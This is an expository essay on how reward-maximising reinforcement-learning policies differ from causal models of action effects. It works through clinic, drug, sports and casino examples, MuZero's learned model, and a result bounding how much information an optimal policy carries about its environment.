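# How a reward-maximising policy differs from a model of the effects of actions

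## What a policy is and what a causal model is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the program's designers assign to what happens. Reinforcement learning usually produces a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every situation the program may meet. Causal inference, which developed in statistics, economics and computer science, is the study of the effects of actions. It produces a causal model, which gives the distribution of outcomes both when someone intervenes to set a variable and when someone only observes.

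A policy specifies what to do in a given situation, while a causal model predicts what would happen if a given action were taken. Schulte and Poupart (2024) draw the same distinction in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, where causal modelling aims to predict the effects of interventions and reinforcement learning aims to select the interventions that bring the most reward. The two are easy to confuse because both connect situations, actions and results. A nurse with a good protocol has the kind of knowledge a policy contains, while a pharmacologist who knows what a drug does at each dose, but has no view on who should take it, has the kind a causal model contains.

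### The decision problem

Work on policies usually starts from the Markov decision process, a simple mathematical picture of an agent (the learner that chooses) acting on an environment (everything else). Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. At each time step, the agent has a state s, the information about the present situation that it can use to choose, and takes an action a. One step later, it receives a reward r and enters a new state s′. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, earlier history makes no further difference to what comes next. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so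 the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and near 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Write π(a | s) for the probability with which policy π picks action a in state s. The objective of reinforcement learning is then to find

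π∗ = the policy π that maximises E[G | π],

where E[G | π] is the expected return when the agent chooses all its actions by π. In a finite problem of this kind, at least one policy does as well as or better than every other from every state, so nobody has to trade one starting point off against another.

Most algorithms get there by way of action values. The action value

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, following π afterwards]

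is the expected return of taking action a in state s and keeping to a given policy from then on. For the best policy, the action values satisfy an equation that ties each one to the next:

Q∗(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ max Q∗(s′, a′) ].

Here p(s′, r | s, a) is the transition function with the reward included, the sum runs over next states and rewards, and the maximum runs over the next action a′. The best action in any state is the one with the highest Q∗.

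The textbook's recycling robot shows what goes into such a number. The robot collects empty cans in an office, and its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for people to bring them or, on a low battery, recharge. Searching on a low battery may run it flat, which gives a reward of −3. Suppose that a completed search brings 2 cans on average and a wait brings 1, that a search takes a high battery to low half the time and runs a low one flat half the time, and that γ = 0.9. Solving the equations for a low battery gives 12.4 for recharging, 12.2 for waiting and 11.3 for searching. Recharging earns no immediate reward, but it is the best choice because a charged robot goes on to find more cans. The 12.4 combines the effect of recharging on the battery, the robot's later behaviour and the reward for each can.

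An agent can learn action values without a transition function. If it averages the returns that followed each action in each state, the averages converge to Q as the number of visits grows. Methods that learn a policy or action values directly are called model-free. Model-based methods first learn a world model, which approximates the transition function or predicts future observations given actions, and then plan with it.

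An agent can learn online, from its own actions as it takes them, or offline, from a fixed record of past behaviour, often somebody else's. In both cases, regret is how much less expected reward a policy earns than the best possible one.

### Seeing and doing

Causal models address a gap in probability theory, which has a rule for revising beliefs after an observation but none for revising them after an action. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, illustrates this with a barometer. A low reading is evidence that a storm is coming, but forcing the needle to that reading is not. Ordinary conditioning on "the barometer reads x" treats both cases alike.

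Pearl's remedy is a second kind of conditioning. P(y | a) is the probability of outcome y among the cases where we observe action a. P(y | do(a)) is the probability of y when someone sets the action to a from outside, whatever would otherwise have determined it. Computing P(y | do(a)) requires a model of what causes what. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses a structural causal model. This has background variables that the model leaves unexplained, a probability distribution over them, and a set of variables of interest. Each variable of interest has a mechanism, a function that determines its value from its direct causes and the background variables. The operation do(a) replaces the action's mechanism with the constant a and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

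When the background influences on different variables are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one term per variable, P(variable | its direct causes). The intervention do(a) removes the action's own term and sets the action to a, leaving the other terms unchanged. On a diagram, it removes the arrows into the action and keeps the arrows out of it, so the action can change only what lies downstream of it.

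Schulte and Poupart take an example from Pearl in which illness causes visits to the doctor, so the joint distribution is P(illness) × P(visit | illness). Suppose that 10 per cent of people are ill in a given week, and that 60 per cent of the ill and 5 per cent of the healthy see a doctor. Out of 1,000 people, 60 ill ones and 45 healthy ones go, so P(illness | visit) is 60/105, or 57 per cent. Among those who stay at home, the figure is 40/895, or about 4 per cent. If everybody is sent to the doctor, the term P(visit | illness) drops out, leaving P(illness). P(illness | do(visit)) is therefore 10 per cent, the same as if everybody stayed at home. Someone who chose between the two actions by comparing 57 per cent with 4 per cent would stay at home to avoid illness, even though staying at home doesn't change the chance of being ill.

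In that example the arrow runs from the outcome to the action. Schulte and Poupart point out that this cannot happen between an action and a later reward, because causes do not come after their effects. A confounder, an unobserved common cause of the action taken and the outcome, can still be a problem.

A confounder can reverse a conclusion. In a model that Bareinboim and colleagues analyse, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all the resistant patients, and no others, have hypertension as a symptom. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with hypertension and seldom to anyone else. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and nobody else does. Without it, 70 per cent of the resistant patients and 30 per cent of the rest survive. In the records, 74 per cent of treated patients survived, compared with 32 per cent of untreated ones. Yet 25 per cent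 of all patients would survive if everybody took the drug, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did.

The effect of an action is the difference in an outcome between taking that action and taking a stated alternative. The drug's average effect, compared with no drug, is therefore a loss of 15 percentage points, while the raw comparison shows a gain of 42. The raw comparison is misleading because about three quarters of the treated patients are resistant, compared with a quarter of the population.

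The doctors' policy in this model is sensible even though the drug does harm on average, because they mostly give it to the group it helps, those with the symptom. If they gave it to exactly the patients with the symptom, 47 per cent of all patients would survive, more than if they treated everybody or nobody, and they already come close to following that rule.

Resistance doesn't distort every comparison either. Pearl shows that, given the direct causes of an action, the prediction of its outcome is the same whether somebody set the action or merely observed it. Here the symptom is the direct cause that links the prescription to resistance. Among patients with the symptom in the records, 100 per cent survived with the drug and 70 per cent without it, and these figures correctly predict their survival if the drug were given or withheld.

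### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions of this kind into three levels, and a two-page note of his, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, gives samples of each:

- Association, or seeing: what does a symptom tell me about a disease?
- Intervention, or doing: if I take aspirin, will my headache go away?
- Counterfactual, or imagining: was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

A counterfactual states what would have happened in a particular case had the action been different. Experiments alone generally cannot settle such statements, since nobody can observe the same patient under both treatments. The drug model shows how much answers at the second and third levels can differ. Giving everyone the drug yields 25 per cent survival, which is a fact about an intervention. But among the patients who went without the drug and died, Bareinboim and colleagues compute that it would have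 saved about 2 per cent. Going untreated and then dying are both signs that a patient lacked the resistance, and the drug could only have hurt patients who lacked it.

A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions at the lower levels. But the same chapter proves that, for almost all structural causal models, data from a lower level do not determine the answers at a higher level. Determining them requires further assumptions, such as a diagram of which variables influence which, and even these are not always enough. The chapter lists reinforcement learning beside the middle level, though researchers disagree about how high a level a reinforcement learner can reach.

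### From a model and a goal to a policy

A clinic with one drug is enough to put the two objects side by side. Patients arrive with a mild or a severe form of an illness, the doctor can see which it is, and the choice is to treat or to wait. The chances of recovery are:

| | Treat | Wait | Effect of treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Severe | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.30 |

The four probabilities, each of the form P(recovery | do(action), severity), are the part of the causal model that the decision needs. They don't specify which action to take, and the drug's manufacturer and its critics could both accept them.

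We now add a goal, which is to maximise a reward of 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Each patient involves a single decision, so the return is just that one reward, and the action values are the chances of recovery. For a mild case, Q(mild, treat) = 0.80 and Q(mild, wait) = 0.90. For a severe case, Q(severe, treat) = 0.50 and Q(severe, wait) = 0.20. The optimal policy is therefore to wait if the case is mild and treat if it is severe.

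The same model can score policies that no one has tried. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, treat a policy as an intervention in its own right. They write do(π) for the operation that removes whatever mechanism used to set the action and puts π in its place. Rules of the form "do x if you see z" need no new machinery, since Pearl (2013), in *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, obtains their evaluation from the analysis of simple interventions do(x). For the clinic the formula is

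P(recovery | do(π)) = Σ P(s) π(a | s) P(recovery | do(a), s),

with the sum over both severities and both actions. If half the patients are mild cases, the optimal policy gives a recovery rate of (0.90 + 0.50)/2, or 70 per cent. Treating everybody gives 65 per cent and treating nobody 55. The regret of treating everybody is thus 0.05 recoveries per patient.

The policy is derived from the model and the goal together. The model cannot be recovered from the policy, because the rule "wait if mild, treat if severe" does not contain the 0.50 or the other three probabilities, and clinics with quite different drugs can share that rule. Deriving the policy requires the goal as much as the model. If the clinic also took the drug's side effects into account, the four probabilities would stay the same, but the rule for severe cases might change.

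In problems with many steps, the transition function plays the same role as the recovery chances here, provided that it describes what happens when the agent acts. The notation p(s′ | s, a) does not show whether it does, so Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee write the transition function explicitly as an interventional quantity, P(s′ | do(a), s). In their toy model of a shop's inventory, an unrecorded error affects both the manager's orders and the next day's stock. When no order goes in, an empty store has a 0.10 chance of being full the next day in the manager's records and a 0.82 chance under intervention, so a planner who used the 0.10 as the interventional probability would be solving the wrong problem.

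A causal model can also cover interventions on any of its variables, whereas a transition function covers only the agent's own actions. For example, a fuller model of the clinic could include a vaccine that turned severe cases into mild ones, which is not among the doctor's choices. The table compares the policy and the causal model for the clinic.

| | Policy | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The present state: mild or severe | The present state, plus an action or other intervention |
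| Output | An action, or a probability for each action | A distribution of outcomes |
| Training signal | Reward, from the agent's own actions or from a record of past behaviour | Outcomes after interventions, or passive records joined to assumptions about what causes what |
| Answerable questions | Should this patient have the drug? | How likely is recovery with the drug, and how likely without it? With the mechanisms specified in full: would this patient have recovered anyway? |

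## What an optimal policy keeps and discards about the environment

Put a second clinic beside the first one. It treats a different illness with a different drug, and its doctors can also see whether a case is mild or severe. The chances of recovery in the two clinics are:

| | Treat | Wait | Effect of treating | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic, mild | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 | Wait |
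| First clinic, severe | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.30 | Treat |
| Second clinic, mild | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 | Wait |
| Second clinic, severe | 0.95 | 0.05 | +0.90 | Treat |

Both clinics have the same optimal policy, but treating 100 severe cases adds 30 recoveries in the first and 90 in the second. Treating 100 mild cases by mistake leads to ten fewer recoveries in the first and one fewer in the second. Somebody who knew only the policies and had to pay for 100 doses of each drug could not tell which clinic would use the money better.

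The optimal policy depends only on the order of the action values. With two actions, the policy reveals the whole ranking, which is the sign of the effect in each state. With five actions, it reveals the best action but not the order of the other four. The policy doesn't determine how far apart the action values are in either case, so each policy is optimal in many environments.

We can measure how much information about the environment an optimal policy keeps. Suppose we know nothing about a clinic and regard every combination of the four recovery chances as equally likely. For mild cases, treating is better than waiting in half the combinations. The same is true, independently, for severe cases, so each of the four possible policies is optimal in a quarter of the combinations. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives us two bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no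 question with even odds.

### How many bits a policy carries

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves a result of this kind for problems with many steps. Its environments have n states and m actions, and the reward is a non-constant function of the state. An environment is a complete transition function, which gives the probability of each of the n possible next states for each of the nm pairs of state and action. The n probabilities for each pair sum to 1, so only n − 1 of them are free, and an environment has nm(n − 1) free parameters.

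An observer starts with a uniform prior, treating all such environments as equally likely, and then learns which deterministic policy is optimal. The theorem is that the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

The proof divides the space of environments into regions, one for each policy. A deterministic policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies.

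The regions have equal volume because of a symmetry. Suppose policy π₁ is optimal in some environment, and let π₂ be any other policy. In every state where the two policies differ, we swap the transition probabilities of the two actions they choose. An agent following π₂ in the new environment moves between states exactly as an agent following π₁ did in the old one, so it earns the same expected reward. Every other policy in the new environment also has an equally good counterpart in the old one, where no policy beats π₁, so π₂ is optimal in the new environment. A second swap restores the original environment, so the swap matches the region where π₁ is optimal exactly with the region where π₂ is. The swap only reorders the transition probabilities, which preserves volume, so the two regions are equally large.

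The argument also depends on ties between policies being negligible. The difference in expected return between two policies is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, a kind of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because π₁ earns more than π₂ in an environment where one action that π₁ takes and π₂ does not leads straight to the state with the highest reward, and every other action leads to a random state. So almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy.

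The mⁿ regions thus fill the whole space in equal shares. If the space has volume V, learning the optimal policy shrinks the possibilities from V to V/mⁿ, and the information gained is

log V − log(V/mⁿ) = n log m.

With 20 states and 5 actions there are about 95 trillion policies, so the optimal one carries 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The transition function has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters, and recording each to just eight binary digits would take 15,200 bits. The gap grows with the size of the problem. With 40 states, the policy carries about 93 bits and the transition function has 7,800 parameters. By the same symmetry, a full ranking of the five actions in each of the 20 states would carry about 138 bits, about three times as many as the policy.

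The theorem applies when the agent observes the state fully and follows an exactly optimal policy that uses no memory or randomness. It covers discounted, finite and time-averaged sums of reward, with a minor exception for rewards that count a single step. It does not cover rewards that depend on the action, and Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal policies to future work.

The observer must also know the reward and that the policy is optimal for it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes a policy and a model of action consequences as two conditional distributions drawn from one joint distribution of actions and future observations. Under probability theory alone, the two can vary independently. The assumption of optimality links them, and without it or a similar assumption, an observer could learn nothing about the transition function from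 the policy.

The result holds for any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, so it does not require the uniform prior, which looks like the least realistic assumption. For every prior, n log m is an upper limit. For example, if doctors were already 90 per cent sure that treating is best for some group of patients, learning the best action for that group would give them about 0.47 bits on average instead of 1.

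Harwood and colleagues present n log m as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal behaviour requires. That name suggests more than the bound establishes, since a table with 20 entries, each naming one of five actions, also takes 46 bits to write down, and nothing in it predicts a next state. The theorem measures information and, as they acknowledge, does not establish what form that information takes inside an agent. It also concerns a single goal, and an agent that succeeds at many goals can reveal far more about its environment.

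### Action values and advantages as effects

Several kinds of object contain more information about the environment than a policy but less than a full causal model. The closest to the policy is the set of action values it maximises. In the clinic example, the action values are the recovery chances, so they differ between the two clinics. More generally, if there is no confounder, Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) is the effect on the expected return of taking action a now instead of action b.

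When there are many actions, it isn't obvious which alternative to compare with. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, compare each action with what the agent would normally do. The result is a standard quantity called the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy throughout. They interpret the advantage as the causal effect of the action on the return, for environments that the agent observes fully and that contain no confounders. In the first clinic, if doctors treated a random half of severe cases, V(severe) would be 0.35 and the advantage of treating would be 0.15. The effect relative to waiting would still be 0.30.

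An action value reflects only the action's effect on the return. Suppose the first clinic subtracts 0.2 from the reward whenever a patient feels sick. An action value of 0.40 could then mean a 50 per cent chance of recovery and a 50 per cent chance of sickness, or a 40 per cent chance of recovery and no sickness.

Action values also depend on what the agent does later. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states in which going up earns 1, going down earns 0, and the agent moves on to the next state either way. With γ = 0.9 and four choices left, the action value of going up is 3.44 if the agent will go up at every later step and 1 if it will always go down, even though the present choice affects only the immediate reward. The difference between the action values of up and down is 1 in both cases. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, Pan and colleagues found that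 advantages changed less than action values as the policy improved during training.

However, the differences can also depend on later behaviour. For the recycling robot with a low battery, recharging was worth 12.4 and waiting 12.2, assuming the robot acted optimally afterwards. If it instead waited for cans for ever, any battery level would be worth 10, since each wait brings in one can. Recharging would then be worth 9 and waiting 10. Compared with waiting, recharging goes from raising the return by about 0.2 to lowering it by 1, although the battery and the office are unchanged. An action value therefore describes the environment together with one later policy.

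The advantage discards more information than the action value does. In another example from Pan and colleagues, the agent's first choice leads to one of two states. Each state has only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The advantage is zero in both states because the agent has no alternative there, even though one state is worth more.

Part of any single return is luck. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extension that treats chance as a second player with an advantage of its own,

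B(s, a, s′) = γV(s′) − γE[V(s′) | s, a],

which is the value of the state that actually followed, minus the value expected beforehand. If we count recovery as a next state worth 1 and ignore discounting, a treated severe patient who recovers in the first clinic had an expected value of 0.50 and 0.50 of luck. In the second clinic the figures are 0.95 and 0.05. Computing this term takes some knowledge of where actions lead, which action values alone do not supply.

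### Models that predict only what planning needs

An agent that plans needs a model, but the model can leave out a great deal. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise with the Bellman update, the basic step in computing values. Given a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

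(T v)(s) = E[ r + γv(s′) ],

where the agent chooses its action by π and the model supplies the reward and the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. Suppose that one model predicts a next state worth 0 or 10 with equal chances, and another predicts a state worth 5 for certain. The two give the same update for that function, though they disagree completely about what will happen.

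Adding policies and functions to the set rules out more models. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition function has 1,900 degrees of freedom. If the policies cover every action, requiring correct updates for ten independent functions leaves at most 1,000 degrees of freedom, and requiring them for twenty leaves only the true transition function.

A model can be good enough for optimal planning without predicting everything about the environment. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that a model give the correct long-run value for every deterministic policy. They prove that the best policy in any such model is also optimal in the real environment. Many different models usually meet this requirement. If some feature of the state never affects the reward, such as the background of an image, a model can meet it whatever it predicts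 about that feature.

A model can even leave out chance. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under continuity conditions, a model that predicts a single next state can give correct one-step values in a random environment. For the first clinic, such a model might predict that a treated severe patient always ends up half recovered, in a state worth 0.50. This prediction would give the correct value despite being wrong about every patient.

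The usual training method can also push models in this direction, including those that represent chance. Voelcker and colleagues show that the method's error score includes the variance of the model's own predicted values, so a model can improve its score by predicting less randomness than there is. They propose subtracting this variance from the score.

The best-known system of this type is MuZero, from the AI company DeepMind, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. One neural network turns the observation, such as a Go board, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action and produces a reward and the next hidden state. A third takes a hidden state and produces a suggested policy and an estimated value. Before each move, MuZero uses these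 networks to search through possible sequences of actions. Training makes the predicted rewards, values and policies match what happened in real play and what the search recommended. It doesn't require hidden states to resemble the environment's real states or contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

This was enough for excellent play. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect one, even at ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training.

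Good play shows that the model is adequate for the positions the search visits. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested it on other behaviour. The researchers trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned.

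The model's predictions for MuZero's own policy were highly accurate over a few steps, but errors grew with the number of steps. He et al. then tested every possible short sequence of actions and found that the model's error was larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. This was less clear in Breakout, possibly because the test there covered only five steps.

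These errors limited planning. MuZero's search normally favours the actions that its suggested policy rates highly. He and colleagues removed that preference and estimated the value of each position by playing on at random inside the model. Search then worked to some extent on the pole task but failed completely on the spacecraft task and Breakout. With the preference restored, search improved on the suggested policy in the pole and spacecraft tasks but not in Breakout. In a further test on the pole task, the preference reduced the model's errors by keeping the search close to familiar actions. This may help explain how an inaccurate model can support strong play.

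This pattern of accuracy is wrong for someone who wants to know the effects of actions, because an effect is a comparison with an alternative action, which may well be one a trained agent almost never takes. The experiments used small deterministic tasks and the original training method, so they don't show that every model trained for planning has this weakness.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained an extra network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. The network reproduced the stones on Go boards accurately. In the Atari games, small moving objects were often blurred or missing, and in Breakout the ball was absent. The hidden state may still have contained information about the ball, because the ball covers so few pixels that a network trained on whole pictures adds little error by leaving it out.

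Their analysis of Gomoku, in which players try to place five stones in a row, shows more clearly that predicted values can be correct when predicted states are not. The search sometimes continued past the end of a game and imagined impossible moves. The reconstructed boards became blurred, but the predicted value still indicated the right winner for about ten imaginary moves. Guei and colleagues also found that value errors partly cancelled when the search averaged over many positions in Go. But errors still mattered in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where simulating thousands of sequences per move made play worse.

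### From the transition function to counterfactuals

A complete transition function covers every possible next state, including differences between states that don't affect the reward. Given any reward that depends on states and actions, it determines the action values of every policy, so it stays useful when the goal changes. Like experiments, it generally can't answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular treated patient would have recovered without treatment.

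Take the severe cases in the first clinic, where 50 per cent recover with the drug and 20 per cent without it. Here are two structural causal models that both give those figures:

| Type of severe patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without the drug | 20% | 0% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 30% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 20% |
| Does not recover either way | 50% | 30% |

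In both models, the drug raises the recovery rate by an average of 30 percentage points, and the optimal policy is to treat. In model A, the drug never prevents a recovery, and 40 per cent of the treated patients who recovered would have recovered without it. In model B, none of the treated patients who recovered would have recovered without the drug, and it prevents one in five severe patients from recovering.

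The sizes of the effects limit how much such models can differ in their counterfactual predictions. In the second clinic, 95 of every 100 severe patients recover with the drug and 5 recover without it. So under any structural causal model, at most 5 of those 95 would have recovered untreated.

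## When an agent learns the effects of its own actions

Researchers disagree about whether learning online teaches an agent what its actions cause. The agent tries actions and records what follows. This resembles running experiments, the standard way to measure effects, so one might expect the agent to learn the effects of its actions.

Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning is not a Causal problem*, argue that a Markov decision process does not become causal just because its designers had an acting agent in mind. The equations for action values use ordinary conditional probabilities such as p(s′ | s, a), and do(a) appears nowhere in them. Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina conclude that reinforcement learning works only with correlations, the lowest of the three levels in Pearl's causal hierarchy.

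Their argument rests on an analogy with algebra. The integers under addition and the integers under multiplication have different structures, and no relabelling turns one into the other. So, they say, methods for multiplication cannot solve an equation in addition. They think association and causation differ in the same way. Association lacks the direction that causation has, because we can write the joint distribution of X and Y as either P(X | Y)P(Y) or P(Y | X)P(X). They conclude that causal tools cannot apply to action values, because action values come from associative operations.

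The analogy fails even within arithmetic. The equation a + a + a = 12 contains only addition, but anyone who knows multiplication can solve it by dividing 12 by 3. Two structures can differ as wholes and still be linked by a rule, so we need to ask whether a rule links conditioning to intervening. The missing direction is not a serious obstacle either, because we can see from an agent's records that each action came before its reward.

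Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina suggest making reinforcement learning causal by replacing p(s′ | s, a) with P(s′ | s, do(a)) in the value equations. The new equations have the same solution as the old ones when the two probabilities are equal, but may have a different one when they are not, as in the inventory example. Whether an agent learns effects therefore depends on how its data arose. Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina are right that the notation doesn't settle this, but that means the notation doesn't support their view either.

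They also cite Pearl as placing reinforcement learning at the lowest level. But when Pearl (2019) asks in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* whether reinforcement learning can predict the effects of interventions as well as a structural causal model can, he answers with "a qualified YES". An agent that intervenes during training can learn the consequences of those interventions, but not of any others.

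### When seeing an action equals setting it

Schulte and Poupart base their case for online learning on the rule from the drug example: once we know all the direct causes of an action, seeing it and setting it give the same prediction. The proof uses the product form of the joint distribution. Let c stand for the direct causes of the action, all of them observed. The joint probability of the causes, the action a and the outcome y is

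P(c, a, y) = P(a | c) × K(c, a, y),

where K collects all the other terms, summed over anything we don't observe. The intervention do(a) removes the term P(a | c) and leaves K alone. To condition on a and c in the original distribution, we divide by a sum over all possible outcomes y′:

P(y | c, a) = P(a | c) K(c, a, y) / Σ P(a | c) K(c, a, y′) = K(c, a, y) / Σ K(c, a, y′) = P(y | c, do(a)).

The term P(a | c) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If a hidden variable u influenced both the action and the outcome, the term would be P(a | c, u), which would not cancel because it varies with u inside the sums. A hidden cause that influences only the action does not create this problem, so an agent can explore by tossing a coin without recording the result.

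The cancellation also requires P(a | c) to be above zero. If an agent never takes action a in situation c, there is no probability conditional on a and c for it to learn from.

Schulte and Poupart apply the rule through a condition they call observation-equivalence, which holds when the policy that produced the data and the policy being learned use the same observations. Online learning normally meets this condition. For example, an agent may follow its current policy most of the time and pick a random action otherwise. The policy it explores with then differs from the one it is learning, but both use the same observations. The condition still holds if the agent stores old experience and reuses it after its policy has changed.

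In the main example, which comes from sport, half of all players and half of all goalkeepers are fit, and the rest are injured. A player near the goal shoots if he is fit and keeps the ball or passes if he is injured. A shot from near the goal scores if the player is fit and the goalkeeper is injured.

An athlete who learns from his own play knows whether he is fit. When he is fit and shoots from near the goal, he scores half the time, and he would score just as often if somebody made him shoot in that situation. His records therefore correctly show the effect of shooting.

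A coach who watches from the stands sees where the players are but not who is injured. He too finds that half of the shots from near the goal score. But if he orders every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots will score, because half of the players who now shoot are injured. In a talk on the same work, Schulte and Poupart describe a hockey coach who copies a successful rival, sees his team score on 25 per cent of its shots instead of 50, and wrongly blames his players.

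The mistake carries over into action values. Suppose that a team that doesn't shoot has an even chance of keeping the ball near the goal, and that the coach wants to evaluate a rule under which players near the goal shoot at random half the time. From his records he would compute the value V of being near the goal as

V = ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ × V, which gives V = 1/3.

With the correct scoring chance of 1/4, the equation becomes V = ½ × ¼ + ½ × ½ × V, which gives V = 1/6, so the coach expects twice as many goals as he will get.

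He could correct the estimate without learning anything about injuries. If he tossed a coin to decide when his own players shot, injured players would shoot as often as fit ones, and he would record that a quarter of the shots scored. That is the right figure for someone who cannot see injuries. He still couldn't use the athlete's better rule, but his estimate for his own rule would be right. His original estimate was wrong because the players in his records had acted on information he lacked.

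In the published version, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), the condition is that the learner can execute the policy that produced the data, which means that its observations include everything that policy used. The coach could not execute "shoot if fit". This version also makes clear that a learner may see more than the earlier actor did.

Learning from other people's records can therefore be safe too. Schulte and Poupart give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first trained on games between expert players. Everything on a Go board is visible, so the records correctly show how a move changes the position. The share of games won after a move is a less reliable measure of the move's effect, since strong players may choose different moves from weak ones and also play the rest of the game better.

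Online learning is safe only if the learner takes account of everything its policy used, including memory. If the athlete shoots only because he remembers that the goalkeeper was limping earlier, but records just his own position and fitness, he will credit the shot with goals that came from the limp. Schulte and Poupart avoid this by treating the agent's beliefs, which summarise its past observations, as part of the situation in which it acts.

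### Agents that do not know why they act

The argument for online learning assumes that an agent knows the causes of its own actions. Schulte and Poupart discuss an objection from Bareinboim, who describes a gambler in a casino whose choices depend on how drunk he is. If he doesn't notice that he is drunk, his drunkenness is a hidden cause of his choices.

In a simple version, the gambler is drunk on half of his visits, and he reaches for the left machine when drunk and the right one when sober. The casino can tell which state he is in, and it sets the machine he will reach for to pay out 10 per cent of the time and the other to pay out 30 per cent. When he follows his habit, he finds that both machines pay out 10 per cent of the time. If he chose by tossing a coin, he would find that both pay out 20 per cent of the time. Either record could lead him to conclude that the choice of machine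 makes no difference. Yet if he noticed which machine he was about to choose and then used the other one, he would win 30 per cent of the time.

His intention is useful because it reveals something about the situation that he cannot observe directly. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee build on this idea with policies that take the agent's intended action as an input.

Schulte and Poupart reply that a computer program is unlikely to have this problem, because its interface defines its inputs and hence the causes of its outputs. This is a good answer for most software, even a large neural network whose inner workings nobody understands, since the rule requires only a record of what went into the choice. A robot could still fail the condition if an overheated motor changed both which movement it made and how well the movement worked, and no sensor recorded the heat. The robot would then be in the same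 position as the gambler. The objection is stronger for people, who often don't know what caused their choices.

### What if, and what if in hindsight

Action values compare possible actions before anyone knows the result. Schulte and Poupart distinguish two questions people ask afterwards. A what-if question takes into account the chosen action, such as "He passed. What if he had shot?" A hindsight question also takes into account what happened next, such as "He passed and the team then scored. What if he had shot?"

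An agent that records all the causes of its actions can answer what-if questions from ordinary conditional probabilities. Once those causes are known, the action taken provides no further information about the situation, so the chance that the agent would have succeeded by doing b instead of a equals its chance of success when it does b in the same situation. Reinforcement learning relies on such comparisons, since improving a policy means finding states where another action would do better than the one the policy recommends.

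The coach cannot answer so easily. If a player near the goal did not shoot, he must have been injured, so he would have had no chance of scoring. The coach therefore needs three different figures for shots from near the goal:

| The coach's question | Chance of a goal |
|---|---|
| How often do players who choose to shoot score? | 1/2 |
| How often would players score if ordered to shoot? | 1/4 |
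| How often would players who did not shoot have scored, had they shot? | 0 |

Hindsight questions are harder even for the athlete. Suppose he is fit and near the goal, doesn't shoot, keeps the ball and scores a moment later. In Schulte and Poupart's model, only an injured goalkeeper lets in a goal, and a goalkeeper's fitness doesn't change during an attack. The athlete would therefore certainly have scored if he had shot earlier, although without hindsight his chance of scoring then was 1/2.

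That answer depends on an assumption about the goalkeeper that the athlete cannot check by playing. Suppose instead that goalkeepers' fitness makes no difference and each shot independently has a 1/2 chance of scoring. Then the earlier shot would have had a 1/2 chance of scoring, even though the later one went in. An attack in this example ends with its first shot, so both accounts predict the same records whatever policy the athlete follows. To choose between the two answers, he needs a structural model that specifies which hidden influences stay the same when the action changes.

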